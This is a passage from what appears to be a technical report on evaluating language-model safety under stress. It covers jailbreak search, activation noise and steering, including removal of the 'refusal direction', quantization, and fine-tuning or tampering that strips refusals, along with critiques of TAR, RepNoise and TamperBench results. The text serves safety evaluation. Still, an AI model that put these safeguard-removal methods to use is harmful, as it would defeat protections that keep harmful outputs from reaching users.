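
Very mild stress was also enough to overcome refusals in AISI's tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's hacking evaluations. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusal. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, didn't stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. Both evaluations were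 designed to measure capability, and neither gives a harmful-output rate.

Picking the most effective of 30 jailbreaks can exaggerate the harmful-output rate, just as picking the worst of 40 stress conditions can, unless the evaluator measures the rate again on new requests. If each jailbreak had a true success rate of 10% and the evaluator tried each on 30 requests, with independent results, the best would appear to succeed on about 22% of them on average. CAISI avoided this problem in a related test of whether malicious text in emails and documents could take over an AI agent. It chose the best attack for each model on a separate development set, then measured the rate on new scenarios. None of the 31 public attacks took over GLM-5.2.

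Success rates become less informative when the attacker is skilled and persistent. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI found jailbreaks for every frontier system it tested, so a rate based on eventual success would be 100% for all of them. The time needed to find a jailbreak did vary, rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours between some models released about six months apart. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed systems. Search time also depends on the testers, so these figures are comparable only if the testers have similar skills and tools.

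Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index in December 2026 that includes a test of common adversarial techniques. The company runs open-weight models locally without safety filters and closed models through their developers' services. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusals. This prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first, but two models with different harmful-output rates can get the same score. Measuring the effect of the adversarial techniques would require separate refusal and compliance rates for the same requests with and without the techniques.

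## Stress on the activations: noise and steering

An evaluator who has a model's weights can stress it without rewording the request by changing its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. This can put the model into internal states that no text would produce.

For each token, Llama 3 8B keeps a list of 4,096 such numbers. Each of its 32 layers takes the list as input and adds something to it, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token. The list can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and some directions in that space seem to matter for particular behaviors. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this "refusal direction" to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones.

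An evaluator can test how close a model is to complying with requests it refuses by gradually increasing a disturbance to its activations until refusals begin to fail. Rewording a request has no such gradual scale and may also change its meaning. However, the disturbed model may be in a state that would never occur in ordinary use.

### How a noise test works

The simplest disturbance is Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, the model continues its computation with

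$$\tilde{h} = h + s\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $z$ is a list of independent random numbers with standard deviation 1, and $s$ is the strength of the noise.

The effect of a given $s$ depends on the layer, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer. Noise that overwhelms an early layer might hardly matter at a late one. The evaluator can allow for this by setting $s = \alpha\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that layer's activations on ordinary text. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise is about a tenth as large as the activations. The effect also depends on how many layers are disturbed. If 32 layers each received independent noise of equal size and passed it on unchanged, the total would be $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, times the noise from one layer.

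*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes activations as sitting in "basins", where the model tends to correct small errors. If so, the harmful-output rate might stay flat at low noise levels and then rise abruptly. A test at two noise levels could easily miss this, so it is better to use at least five or six.

The first run should have the noise software switched on and $s$ set to zero, to check that the software alone changes nothing. The evaluator then raises $s$ in steps, using the same $z$ at every step so that new random numbers don't cause jumps in the curve. Repeating the procedure with new draws of $z$ shows how much the curve depends on them. The evaluator plots the harmful-output rate, the refusal rate and utility against $s$. Testing every layer at every value of $s$ produces many comparisons, which need the corrections described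 earlier.

### Two noise studies

The abstract of *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) reports that Gaussian noise raised harmful-output rates by up to 27% (p < 0.001). It also reports that deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection and that the models' reasoning stayed largely intact.

It is unclear from the abstract whether the 27% is in percentage points or relative to the baseline. In the running example, a rise of 27 points would take the rate from 8% to 35%, or from 32 harmful answers to 140. A relative rise of 27% would take it only to about 10%, or 41 answers. "Up to" means 27% is the largest of several results, so the typical effect was presumably smaller.

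The abstract also doesn't name the models, benchmark, judge or statistical test. The p-value depends heavily on what counted as an observation. Suppose ten noise draws on the same 400 requests each gave the earlier split of 30 newly harmful answers to 10 newly harmless ones. Treating the 4,000 pairs as independent would lower the p-value from 0.002 to about $10^{-23}$, even though there would still be only 400 distinct requests.

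Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed dose–response curve in *Aligned but Fragile*. They added noise to the activations of Llama 3 8B and ran all of HarmBench's requests except the copyright ones. Three judges labeled the answers. In the table, accuracy is an average over 11 ordinary tasks, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Noise ($\alpha$) | Perplexity | Accuracy | HarmBench's judge | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
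|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weakest | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Strongest | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Every harmful-output rate in the table is a multiple of 1/600, which is consistent with 300 requests run twice. With that many requests, the rise at the weakest noise could be chance. The rises at 0.08 and 0.10 are much harder to explain as chance, and they appear with all three judges.

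At the strongest noise, the harmful-output rate levels off according to HarmBench's judge but rises by about 25 points according to each of the others. The most likely explanation is that much of the text had become incoherent. A search for refusal phrases counts such text as harmful, and Llama Guard 3 probably flagged much of it too. The paper concludes that stronger disturbances do more damage to safety. This holds up to 0.10, but above that it depends on the judge.

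Utility fell along with safety in this experiment. Accuracy had dropped by 11 points at 0.10, so the noise did more than suppress refusals. This doesn't contradict Shahani and colleagues' finding about reasoning, because the tasks and noise strengths may differ. But their result would be more informative if reasoning remained intact at the same noise strength that produced the 27% rise, which is unclear from the abstract.

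Liu and colleagues also gave the model 100 more steps of safety training and repeated the test. Without noise, the harmful-output rate measured by HarmBench's judge fell from 10.7% to 6.7%. Noise at 0.10 then raised it by 14.4 points, compared with 15.0 before the extra training. The rise in answers without refusal phrases also hardly changed, but the rise measured by Llama Guard 3 shrank from 29 points to 20. The extra training made the model safer at every noise level without clearly making it more resistant to noise. This roughly agrees with Shahani and colleagues, although "deeper" in their abstract could mean something other than more training, such as training that makes refusals last beyond the first few words.

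*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Ryo, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) proposes noise as a defense against jailbreaks. The method adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens and aggregates the results as the model generates each token. The noise may disrupt text that an attacker has carefully optimized. The same noise could therefore raise the harmful-output rate on plain requests and lower it under attack, so the two conditions need separate tests.

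### Steering for harmless purposes

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations instead of random numbers:

$$\tilde{h} = h + m\,v.$$

Researchers usually obtain $v$ by averaging the difference in activations between texts that show some behavior and texts that don't. The multiplier $m$ sets the strength, and a negative $m$ reverses the direction. Developers use steering to change a model's style or output format without retraining it. Several 2026 studies found that steering for these purposes also weakened refusals.

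*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of steering vector on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One was meant to make the models comply more with ordinary requests, and the other to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Each model received HarmBench's 400 requests without any jailbreak, and HarmBench's judge classified the responses. Compliance steering raised Llama 3's harmful-output rate from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%.

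The compliance result is not very surprising, because a vector that suppresses refusals in general will probably suppress justified ones too. Xiong and colleagues made the compliance vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers to harmless questions, then steered away from refusal. For Llama 3, the benefit also didn't justify the loss of safety, since refusals of harmless requests only fell from 2% to zero. The JSON result is better evidence of an unintended side effect, because answering in JSON doesn't require a model to refuse less.

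The measured size of the effect also depended on the judge. Xiong and colleagues measured refusals on SORRY-Bench with a small classifier and with the benchmark's own judge. The unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% of the harmful requests according to the classifier and 86% according to SORRY-Bench's judge. Compliance steering lowered these rates by 14 and 56 points, respectively. JSON steering on Gemma lowered the refusal rate by 15 points according to the classifier and by 5 according to SORRY-Bench's judge. Part of the 15-point drop may come from refusals in JSON that the classifier failed to recognize.

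Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a wider range of behaviors. They made vectors for nine traits, including openness, flattery and self-awareness, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They ran JailbreakBench's 100 requests at seven values of $m$, including zero, and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. On plain requests, steering typically changed the harmful-output rate by less than 15 points. When combined with simple jailbreak templates, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. Openness and flattery generally raised it. Steering toward coordinating with other AIs lowered it, which would be hard to predict from the trait's description.

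The study used one greedy answer per request, so small changes in its figures mean little. The figures also leave out incoherent answers, though these made up less than 5% of the total in nearly every condition.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, followed this up by testing three traits on three models under seven conditions (plain requests and six attacks). StrongREJECT's judge scored the answers. The table gives the mean harmful-output rate over all traits and conditions, with the worst single result in parentheses.

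| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed from the vector | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The averages don't show the large difference between plain requests and attacks. On Qwen2.5 14B, steering raised the harmful-output rate by only 1.4 percentage points on plain requests but by 37 points under one automated attack. An evaluator who tested the steered model only with plain requests would probably have called the steering safe.

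### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain it?

Li and colleagues argue that the side effect occurs when a vector made for one purpose happens to point partly against the refusal direction, so that adding it weakens refusals. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

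For each model, regressions related the nine vectors' overlap with the refusal direction to their effect on the harmful-output rate. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction generally raised the rate, and vectors that pointed along it lowered the rate. With a jailbreak that dictates the opening of the answer, overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the rate between vectors in five of the six models. In the smallest model it accounted for 2%, although the relationship appeared there on plain requests. Each regression has only nine points, but the pattern held in nearly all combinations of model and condition.

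A correlation this strong could still arise if overlap merely accompanied the real cause. To test for causation, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r},$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If overlap were the whole explanation, the effect on safety should have nearly disappeared. It shrank by only 11% to 25%, on average, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci's table shows a similar result, with modest improvements in the mean rate and almost none in the worst case for two of the three models.

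One explanation is that refusal depends on several directions, not only $\hat{r}$. Another is that later layers rebuild what the researchers removed. Both are plausible, but the results also fit the more general explanation that any large push to the activations damages refusals to some extent. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering either way along the same vector raised the harmful-output rate under several attacks, whereas overlap alone should raise it one way and lower it the other. Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering along random directions was enough to break safety.

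Li and Kasneci then used optimization to search for a better direction to remove. This worked well, as the last column of the table shows, and the vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average. They conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can largely be separated from the useful part.

This is impressive as a practical remedy but weaker evidence about the cause. Subtracting $(v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$ is the same as adding a second steering vector, and the procedure selects that vector to preserve refusals. The subtraction may therefore offset the damage by pushing the model toward refusal, rather than remove the component that caused it. Rates below the unsteered baseline on both Qwen models suggest at least some offsetting, and Li and Kasneci acknowledge that their method can strengthen refusals beyond the original level.

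### How training changes the result

The training method also matters for activation tests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Another added written reasoning about why each request was safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

ORPO generally gave the lowest harmful-output rates. On adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, the rate for Gemma was 3.4% with ORPO, compared with 38.6% for training with reasoning and 44.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Llama Guard 3 was the judge. The ORPO version of Gemma also refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the version trained with reasoning refused 0.8%.

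The most useful comparison for activation tests is between two versions of Qwen3, one trained with ordinary fine-tuning and the other with reasoning. Their WildJailbreak rates were nearly the same, at 35.3% and 36.6% respectively. But the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning, and rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning. Adding noise at one middle layer might therefore make one version look more fragile than the other only because of the layer chosen. Nguyen and colleagues also found that how reliably steering changes refusals depends on the model's architecture, so a layer that works well for testing one model may be a poor choice for another.

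### Controls for a causal claim

Suppose a JSON vector raises the rate in the running example from 8% to 13%. Steering caused the increase, since nothing else changed, but the evaluator can't yet attribute it to JSON formatting, because any vector of the same length might have had the same effect.

The obvious control is to add random vectors of equal length at the same layer and tokens. If they give rates around 12%, most of the rise comes from disturbing the model in any direction. If the rates stay near 8%, the specific direction matters. Using 19 random vectors also allows a simple significance test, because a JSON vector no different from the others would have a 1 in 20 chance of giving the highest rate. Li and colleagues report no random vectors, so disturbing the model in any direction could still explain their results.

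Random vectors can be too weak a control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it barely overlaps with the refusal direction or any other direction the model uses. A vector made from real text lies along directions in which activations vary. A stricter control would be the difference between the mean activations of two random groups of harmless texts, scaled to the same length as the JSON vector. If that also raised the harmful-output rate, the JSON vector's effect would have little to do with formatting.

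The evaluator also needs to control for utility, because a disturbance that damages everything will damage refusals too. The evaluator can compare two disturbances at strengths that lower utility by the same amount. If the JSON vector and a random vector both lower accuracy by 2 points but only the JSON vector raises the harmful-output rate, general damage is a poor explanation for the increase.

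This requires a utility test that can detect a loss. Li and colleagues report that steering left general performance almost unchanged, but some of their figures are doubtful. On a trivia test, each of the four Qwen models had the same score, to one decimal place, in six steered conditions as without steering. Steering strong enough to change refusals would normally change at least a few trivia answers, so the vectors may not have been active in that test. Gemma scored 22% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, so it had almost no performance to lose.

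A disturbance might also make a model more inclined to agree with anything. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested for this while studying whether models can detect disturbances to their own activations. It used Gaussian noise and dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero. The models answered neutral questions about a disturbed sentence, such as whether it was in French or English, and others with no right answer, such as how a coin had landed. For most models, the strongest disturbances made correct "yes" answers only slightly less common. Later stages of training had made one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, more likely to say "no" when the answer was unclear. If noise weakened such a habit, the result could look like a loss of refusals. Adding a few neutral questions to a stress test takes little effort and would help check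 for this.

Human checks of the judge matter most at high doses. At the strongest noise in Liu and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's judge differ by about 118 of 300 answers, which one person could read in two hours. Hiding the condition from the reader works less well here than in other stress tests, because garbled text reveals it. Mixing in answers from several doses helps a little.

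### Noise as a substitute for real faults

Tests with Gaussian noise are of practical interest because the noise resembles errors that occur in ordinary use, such as those from approximate arithmetic. Many systems round activations to fewer digits to save time and memory. If the gap between neighboring allowed values is $\Delta$, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$.

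If a layer's activations stay within four standard deviations of their average, rounding them to four bits (16 values) gives an error of about 0.15 standard deviations, and rounding them to eight bits (256 values) gives an error of about 0.009. The four-bit error is larger than the noise at which Liu and colleagues found clear damage, and the eight-bit error is far smaller. But one extreme activation can stretch the range that the values must cover. If the range had to cover 50 standard deviations in each direction, the eight-bit error would be about 0.11.

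Liu and colleagues also tested rounding itself. With both weights and activations at four bits, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 56.0%, close to the 56.9% under noise at 0.10. The harmful-output rate by HarmBench's judge was 25.7% in both cases, and by Llama Guard 3 it was 37.0% with rounding and 37.3% with noise. Only the search for refusal phrases showed a clear difference, with 41.3% for rounding and 31.5% for noise. On this evidence, noise is a good substitute for coarse rounding when both reduce utility by the same amount. The match was worse for milder rounding. Rounding only the weights lowered accuracy about as much as the weakest noise did, but the rate by HarmBench's judge was 21.0%, compared with 14.2% for the noise.

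Rounding also differs from noise because the same activations produce the same error every time, so a request that gets a harmful answer because of rounding may get one on every attempt. Noise that is drawn anew on each attempt spreads the harmful answers over different requests and attempts. Rounding and noise could therefore produce the same one-shot rate but quite different best-of-K rates.

Hardware faults are harder to imitate with Gaussian noise, which changes every activation slightly. A faulty memory chip might flip a single bit and make one activation thousands of times too large while leaving the others untouched. An evaluator concerned about such faults would do better to flip bits at random. To test the effect of approximate arithmetic, the evaluator of an open-weight model can usually run the model in the number format that people will use instead of adding noise.

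## Stress on the weights: compression, fine-tuning and tampering

People often change a model's weights before they use it. They may compress the model to fit cheaper hardware, train it further on examples from their own work, or try to remove its refusals. Noise and steering have to be applied every time the model runs, but a change to the weights is permanent, and whoever makes it can publish the altered model. For the most part, ordinary changes need average-case tests and deliberate tampering needs worst-case tests.

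### Compressing the weights

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization cuts this to eight, four or even two bits by rounding every weight to the nearest allowed value:

$$\tilde{w} = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between neighboring values. Over the same range, the gap is 17 times as wide at four bits as at eight, and five times wider again at two bits, which allow only 4 values. Software limits the damage by giving each small group of weights its own range. At four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b comes already compressed, at about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the baseline in a stress test of that model is itself a quantized model.

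Coarse rounding appears to be more dangerous than mild rounding. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues in which two-bit models were more vulnerable than four-bit or eight-bit ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, rounding only the weights of Llama 3 8B roughly doubled the harmful-output rate. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only about 3 points, so someone who tested only that would have noticed little change.

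Beyer and colleagues measured a 6-point fall in attack success after switching to 8-bit numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result gives no sign that 8-bit rounding is harmful, but it is too imprecise to rule out harm.

Quantization can also undo unlearning, according to a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues cited in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A likely reason is that unlearning moves each weight only slightly. If it moves a weight by 2% of the gap $\Delta$, there is about a 98% chance that the old and new values round to the same number. The few weights that round to a different number move by a whole gap, so rounding doesn't erase the change entirely but makes it much noisier. Refusal training that makes only small changes to the weights might be vulnerable in the same way.

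Quantization programs choose their ranges differently, some by using sample text, so two four-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. Testing a single compressed file therefore gives only one observation of four-bit quantization, no matter how many requests the test includes.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Fraser and colleagues measured how much this effect depends on chance. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. This produced 100 saved versions, or checkpoints, and a control experiment added 50 more. Each checkpoint answered SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, and the benchmark's own judge labeled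 the answers.

The harmful-output rate rose substantially in every combination, but the size of the rise varied. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained identically except for the seed had rates of 0.73 and 0.82 after four passes through the same data, a difference of about 40 requests.

Sampling probably accounts for part of the 9-point gap, because these answers were sampled at temperature 0.7. If the five models had been identical and every answer an independent draw, the highest and lowest rates would still have differed by about 4.6 points on average. The gap is also the largest of many in the study. However, rates also varied between seeds at temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no variation, so the seed seems to matter.

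A range of 9 points among five runs implies a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. A researcher who fine-tuned one model with a protective method and one without could therefore see a 10-point improvement even if the method had no effect. Averaging five seeds for each would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.5 points. Fraser and colleagues give a similar warning about temperature. Averaged over seeds, the Llama models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but someone who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite.

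The control experiment tested whether the damage came from the new data or from the fine-tuning process, which included four-bit quantization. The researchers kept the same questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones generated by Llama. By the end of fine-tuning, these answers had raised the harmful-output rate only slightly, and with one dataset the model was safer than the original after the first pass. The content or format of the human-written answers therefore seems to cause most of the damage. The result is also indirect evidence that four-bit quantization did little harm to this model.

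The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pre-trained versions. If the researchers used those, part of the rise in the harmful-output rate could instead come from the models learning to answer requests at all, rather than from a loss of refusals. A model trained on its own poor answers would learn much less of this. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, saw such a change when they read ten outputs from the pre-trained version of a small Llama 3 model. Before fine-tuning on harmful data, none of the outputs answered the request, and nine continued the text of the prompt. Afterwards, eight of ten contained an answer.

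The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench's judge in four-bit form to save memory. The judge's published agreement with human ratings, a kappa of 0.81, was measured in the benchmark's original tests, so it may not hold for the compressed judge or for answers from fine-tuned models.

### Two safeguards that seemed to survive fine-tuning

In 2024 two research groups published safeguards meant to withstand deliberate fine-tuning. The first, RepNoise, trained Llama 2 7B so that its internal representations of harmful questions resembled random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), simulated tampering during training so that the model would learn to resist it. Its main version removed knowledge related to biological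 weapons from Llama 3 8B. TAR's developers tested it against 28 simulated adversaries and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

In December 2024 Qi and colleagues re-tested the published models and found that small changes to the evaluation could reverse the original conclusions. The original RepNoise test had no randomness, because its code presented the training examples in a fixed order and used greedy decoding. Qi and colleagues first shuffled the examples and repeated the attack with five seeds. Under two of the three training setups, the most harmful of the five resulting models was about as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 after the same attack. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, so the developers had reported them accurately, but from a single run.

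TAR gave a similar result. Llama 3 protected with TAR scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, no better than guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. With five seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to Llama 3's accuracy before TAR.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a safeguard is durable. If an attack works with 20% of seeds, three attempts will all fail 51% of the time, but an attacker who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success and can discard the failures.

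The results also depended on the fine-tuning code, which both groups had written themselves. When Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks with a widely used standard program, the attacks succeeded more often and their results varied less between seeds. A small change to the training schedule had a similar effect on TAR. Some of the original attacks had apparently failed because training became unstable in its first few steps, so those failures were partly due to the attacker's code.

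Changing the prompt template changed the result for the first version of TAR, even without fine-tuning. Its accuracy was near 25% in WMDP's official format, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's chat template and had GPT-4o or people read the full answers. Accuracy then exceeded 45%. The model had kept much of the knowledge, but the official format did not elicit it.

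TAR's developers independently released a second version after finding that their training data was contaminated. This version passed the template test, but it often responded to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The following table shows other side effects of the safeguard in the models before any tampering.

| | Llama 3 8B | With TAR, version 1 | With TAR, version 2 |
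|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Perplexity of answers on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| Harmful-output rate on SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful-output rate on HEx-PHI, another request set | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

Higher perplexity here means less fluent answers. The collapse in math would be hard to guess from the general-knowledge score, which fell by only 10 points. TAR also raised the harmful-output rate on ordinary harmful requests, possibly because TAR training overwrote some of the earlier refusal training.

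Filtering the pre-training data has since proved more resistant to fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Filtering prevents a model from learning certain facts but doesn't teach it to refuse requests, so this result isn't evidence of a low harmful-output rate. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defense in the study withstood an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning.

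### How TamperBench searches for the worst case

The re-tests suggest that an evaluation of tampering should try many variations of each attack. Hossain and colleagues turned this into a standard procedure and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added safeguards. They used nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, six fine-tune it on harmful text, and one disturbs its internal representations without changing the weights. For each pair of a model and a kind of fine-tuning, the procedure is as follows:

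1. Measure the original model's harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1, and its utility with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question.
2. Run 40 trials with different training settings. A search program uses the results of earlier trials to choose settings that are likely to give a higher StrongREJECT score.
3. Measure harmfulness and utility again after every trial.
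4. Discard trials in which utility fell by more than 10% of its original value.
5. Report the highest remaining StrongREJECT score.

This comes to 6,720 fine-tuned models. The attack on internal representations had no such search, because each run requires seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. The lack of a search may partly explain the attack's milder results on the larger models.

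All 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning were similarly effective, with mean scores between 0.76 and 0.84. In smaller trials on larger models, Qwen3 32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so larger models were not obviously more resistant.

These are average StrongREJECT scores, not harmful-output rates. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B refused about 10% of requests and its other answers scored about 0.95 on average, giving a mean score of about 0.85 (0.90 × 0.95). The pre-trained version of Qwen3 0.6B refused a similar share, 12%, but had a lower mean score of 0.76 because its answers were worse. A low score after tampering can therefore come from a weak model or from durable refusals.

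The models' starting scores also varied. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after it, so reporting only the final score would exaggerate the effect of tampering on this model.

### Why there is a limit on lost utility

Without the limit, the search can find models that comply with every request but have little capability left. In one case, the settings that gave Qwen3 8B its highest StrongREJECT score cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, where guessing gives 10%. Such a model may produce confident, detailed nonsense that can still score highly on StrongREJECT. Hossain and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker wants a model that is compliant and capable.

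The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary. Relaxing it to 20% raised the scores, most noticeably for two of the Qwen3 models. The limit is also hard to apply precisely with 560 questions. For a model that starts at 45%, it allows a loss of up to 4.5 points, but the standard error of each accuracy score is about 2 points, so some trials will pass or fail by luck.

A multiple-choice exam also misses some kinds of damage. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning away safeguards typically lowered the quality of Llama 3 models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. Hossain and colleagues found that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, math and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A fall in MMLU-Pro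 therefore usually means wider damage, but this result doesn't show that a stable score rules damage out.

A safeguard that badly damages a model can look successful, because the limit is relative to the model's own starting point. The published TAR model had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than ordinary Llama 3 8B, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 18% before any tampering, versus about 45% for the ordinary model. The procedure then required attacks to stay within 10% of that low figure.

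Most other safeguards made little difference against the full search, but some helped against a much weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a safeguard called Booster to resist the weaker attack, and it cut Qwen3 8B's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full search, scores still reached at least 0.82 with every version of the safeguards they tuned. A safeguard like this could help against careless fine-tuning without stopping a determined attacker.

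For Llama 3 8B, the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning gave an average score of 0.35, but the search again picked the most harmful of 40 trials. The study describes these runs as simulations of accidental misuse. Ordinary users don't choose their settings to maximize harm, so the result is better described as a worst case for fine-tuning on harmless text.

### Does the best of 40 trials overstate the harm?

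The paper uses the same StrongREJECT scores to choose the winning trial and to report its result. It describes no separate set of requests for the final measurement, so some of the winning trial's lead over the others will be due to luck.

For a rough estimate, suppose that all 40 trials produced equally harmful models. If about 10% of the answers score 0 and most of the others score close to 1, the average over StrongREJECT's 313 requests has a standard error of about 0.017. The highest of 40 independent averages would exceed the true value by about 2.2 standard errors, or roughly 0.04. For a model's worst score over all nine kinds of tampering, which is the highest of 321 results, the excess would be about 0.05.

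The real inflation is probably smaller than 0.05. The trials share the same requests, so an easy set raises all their scores together. Some trials are also more harmful than others, so fewer have a chance of scoring highest by luck. Even subtracting the full 0.05 from the lowest worst-case score would leave about 0.69, so the finding that all 21 models are easy to tamper with still holds. The differences among scores between 0.86 and 0.90 may not be real.

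If one seed happens to produce a more harmful model, the attacker can keep that model and continue to benefit from it. The reported score is too high only to the extent that the winning model got lucky answers or suits these particular requests unusually well. Testing that model on new requests would separate this inflation from the real difference in harmfulness, and would take one extra evaluation per pair instead of 40.

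Some evidence suggests that the harm extends beyond StrongREJECT's requests. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, increases in StrongREJECT scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with increases on JailbreakBench and 0.66 with increases on a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. These correlations support the ordering of the results more than their exact size.

The choice of judge probably affects the scores more than selection does. Llama 3 8B's average score under malicious tampering was 0.85 when GPT-4o mini applied StrongREJECT's rubric, but 0.76 when a small fine-tuned judge scored the answers. The small judge was trained on scores produced with the rubric, so the two are not independent even where they agree. Hossain and colleagues read a few outputs themselves and sorted them by type, but didn't grade their harmfulness. For now, the finding that every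 model scored above 0.74 is best read as a result from one judge.

### The gap between safeguarded and stripped models

Dombrowski and colleagues summarize the effect of tampering in a way that combines willingness and knowledge. They multiply a model's accuracy on WMDP, $a$, by its compliance rate on dangerous questions, $c$, and call the product its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the change in this product when someone removes the safeguards:

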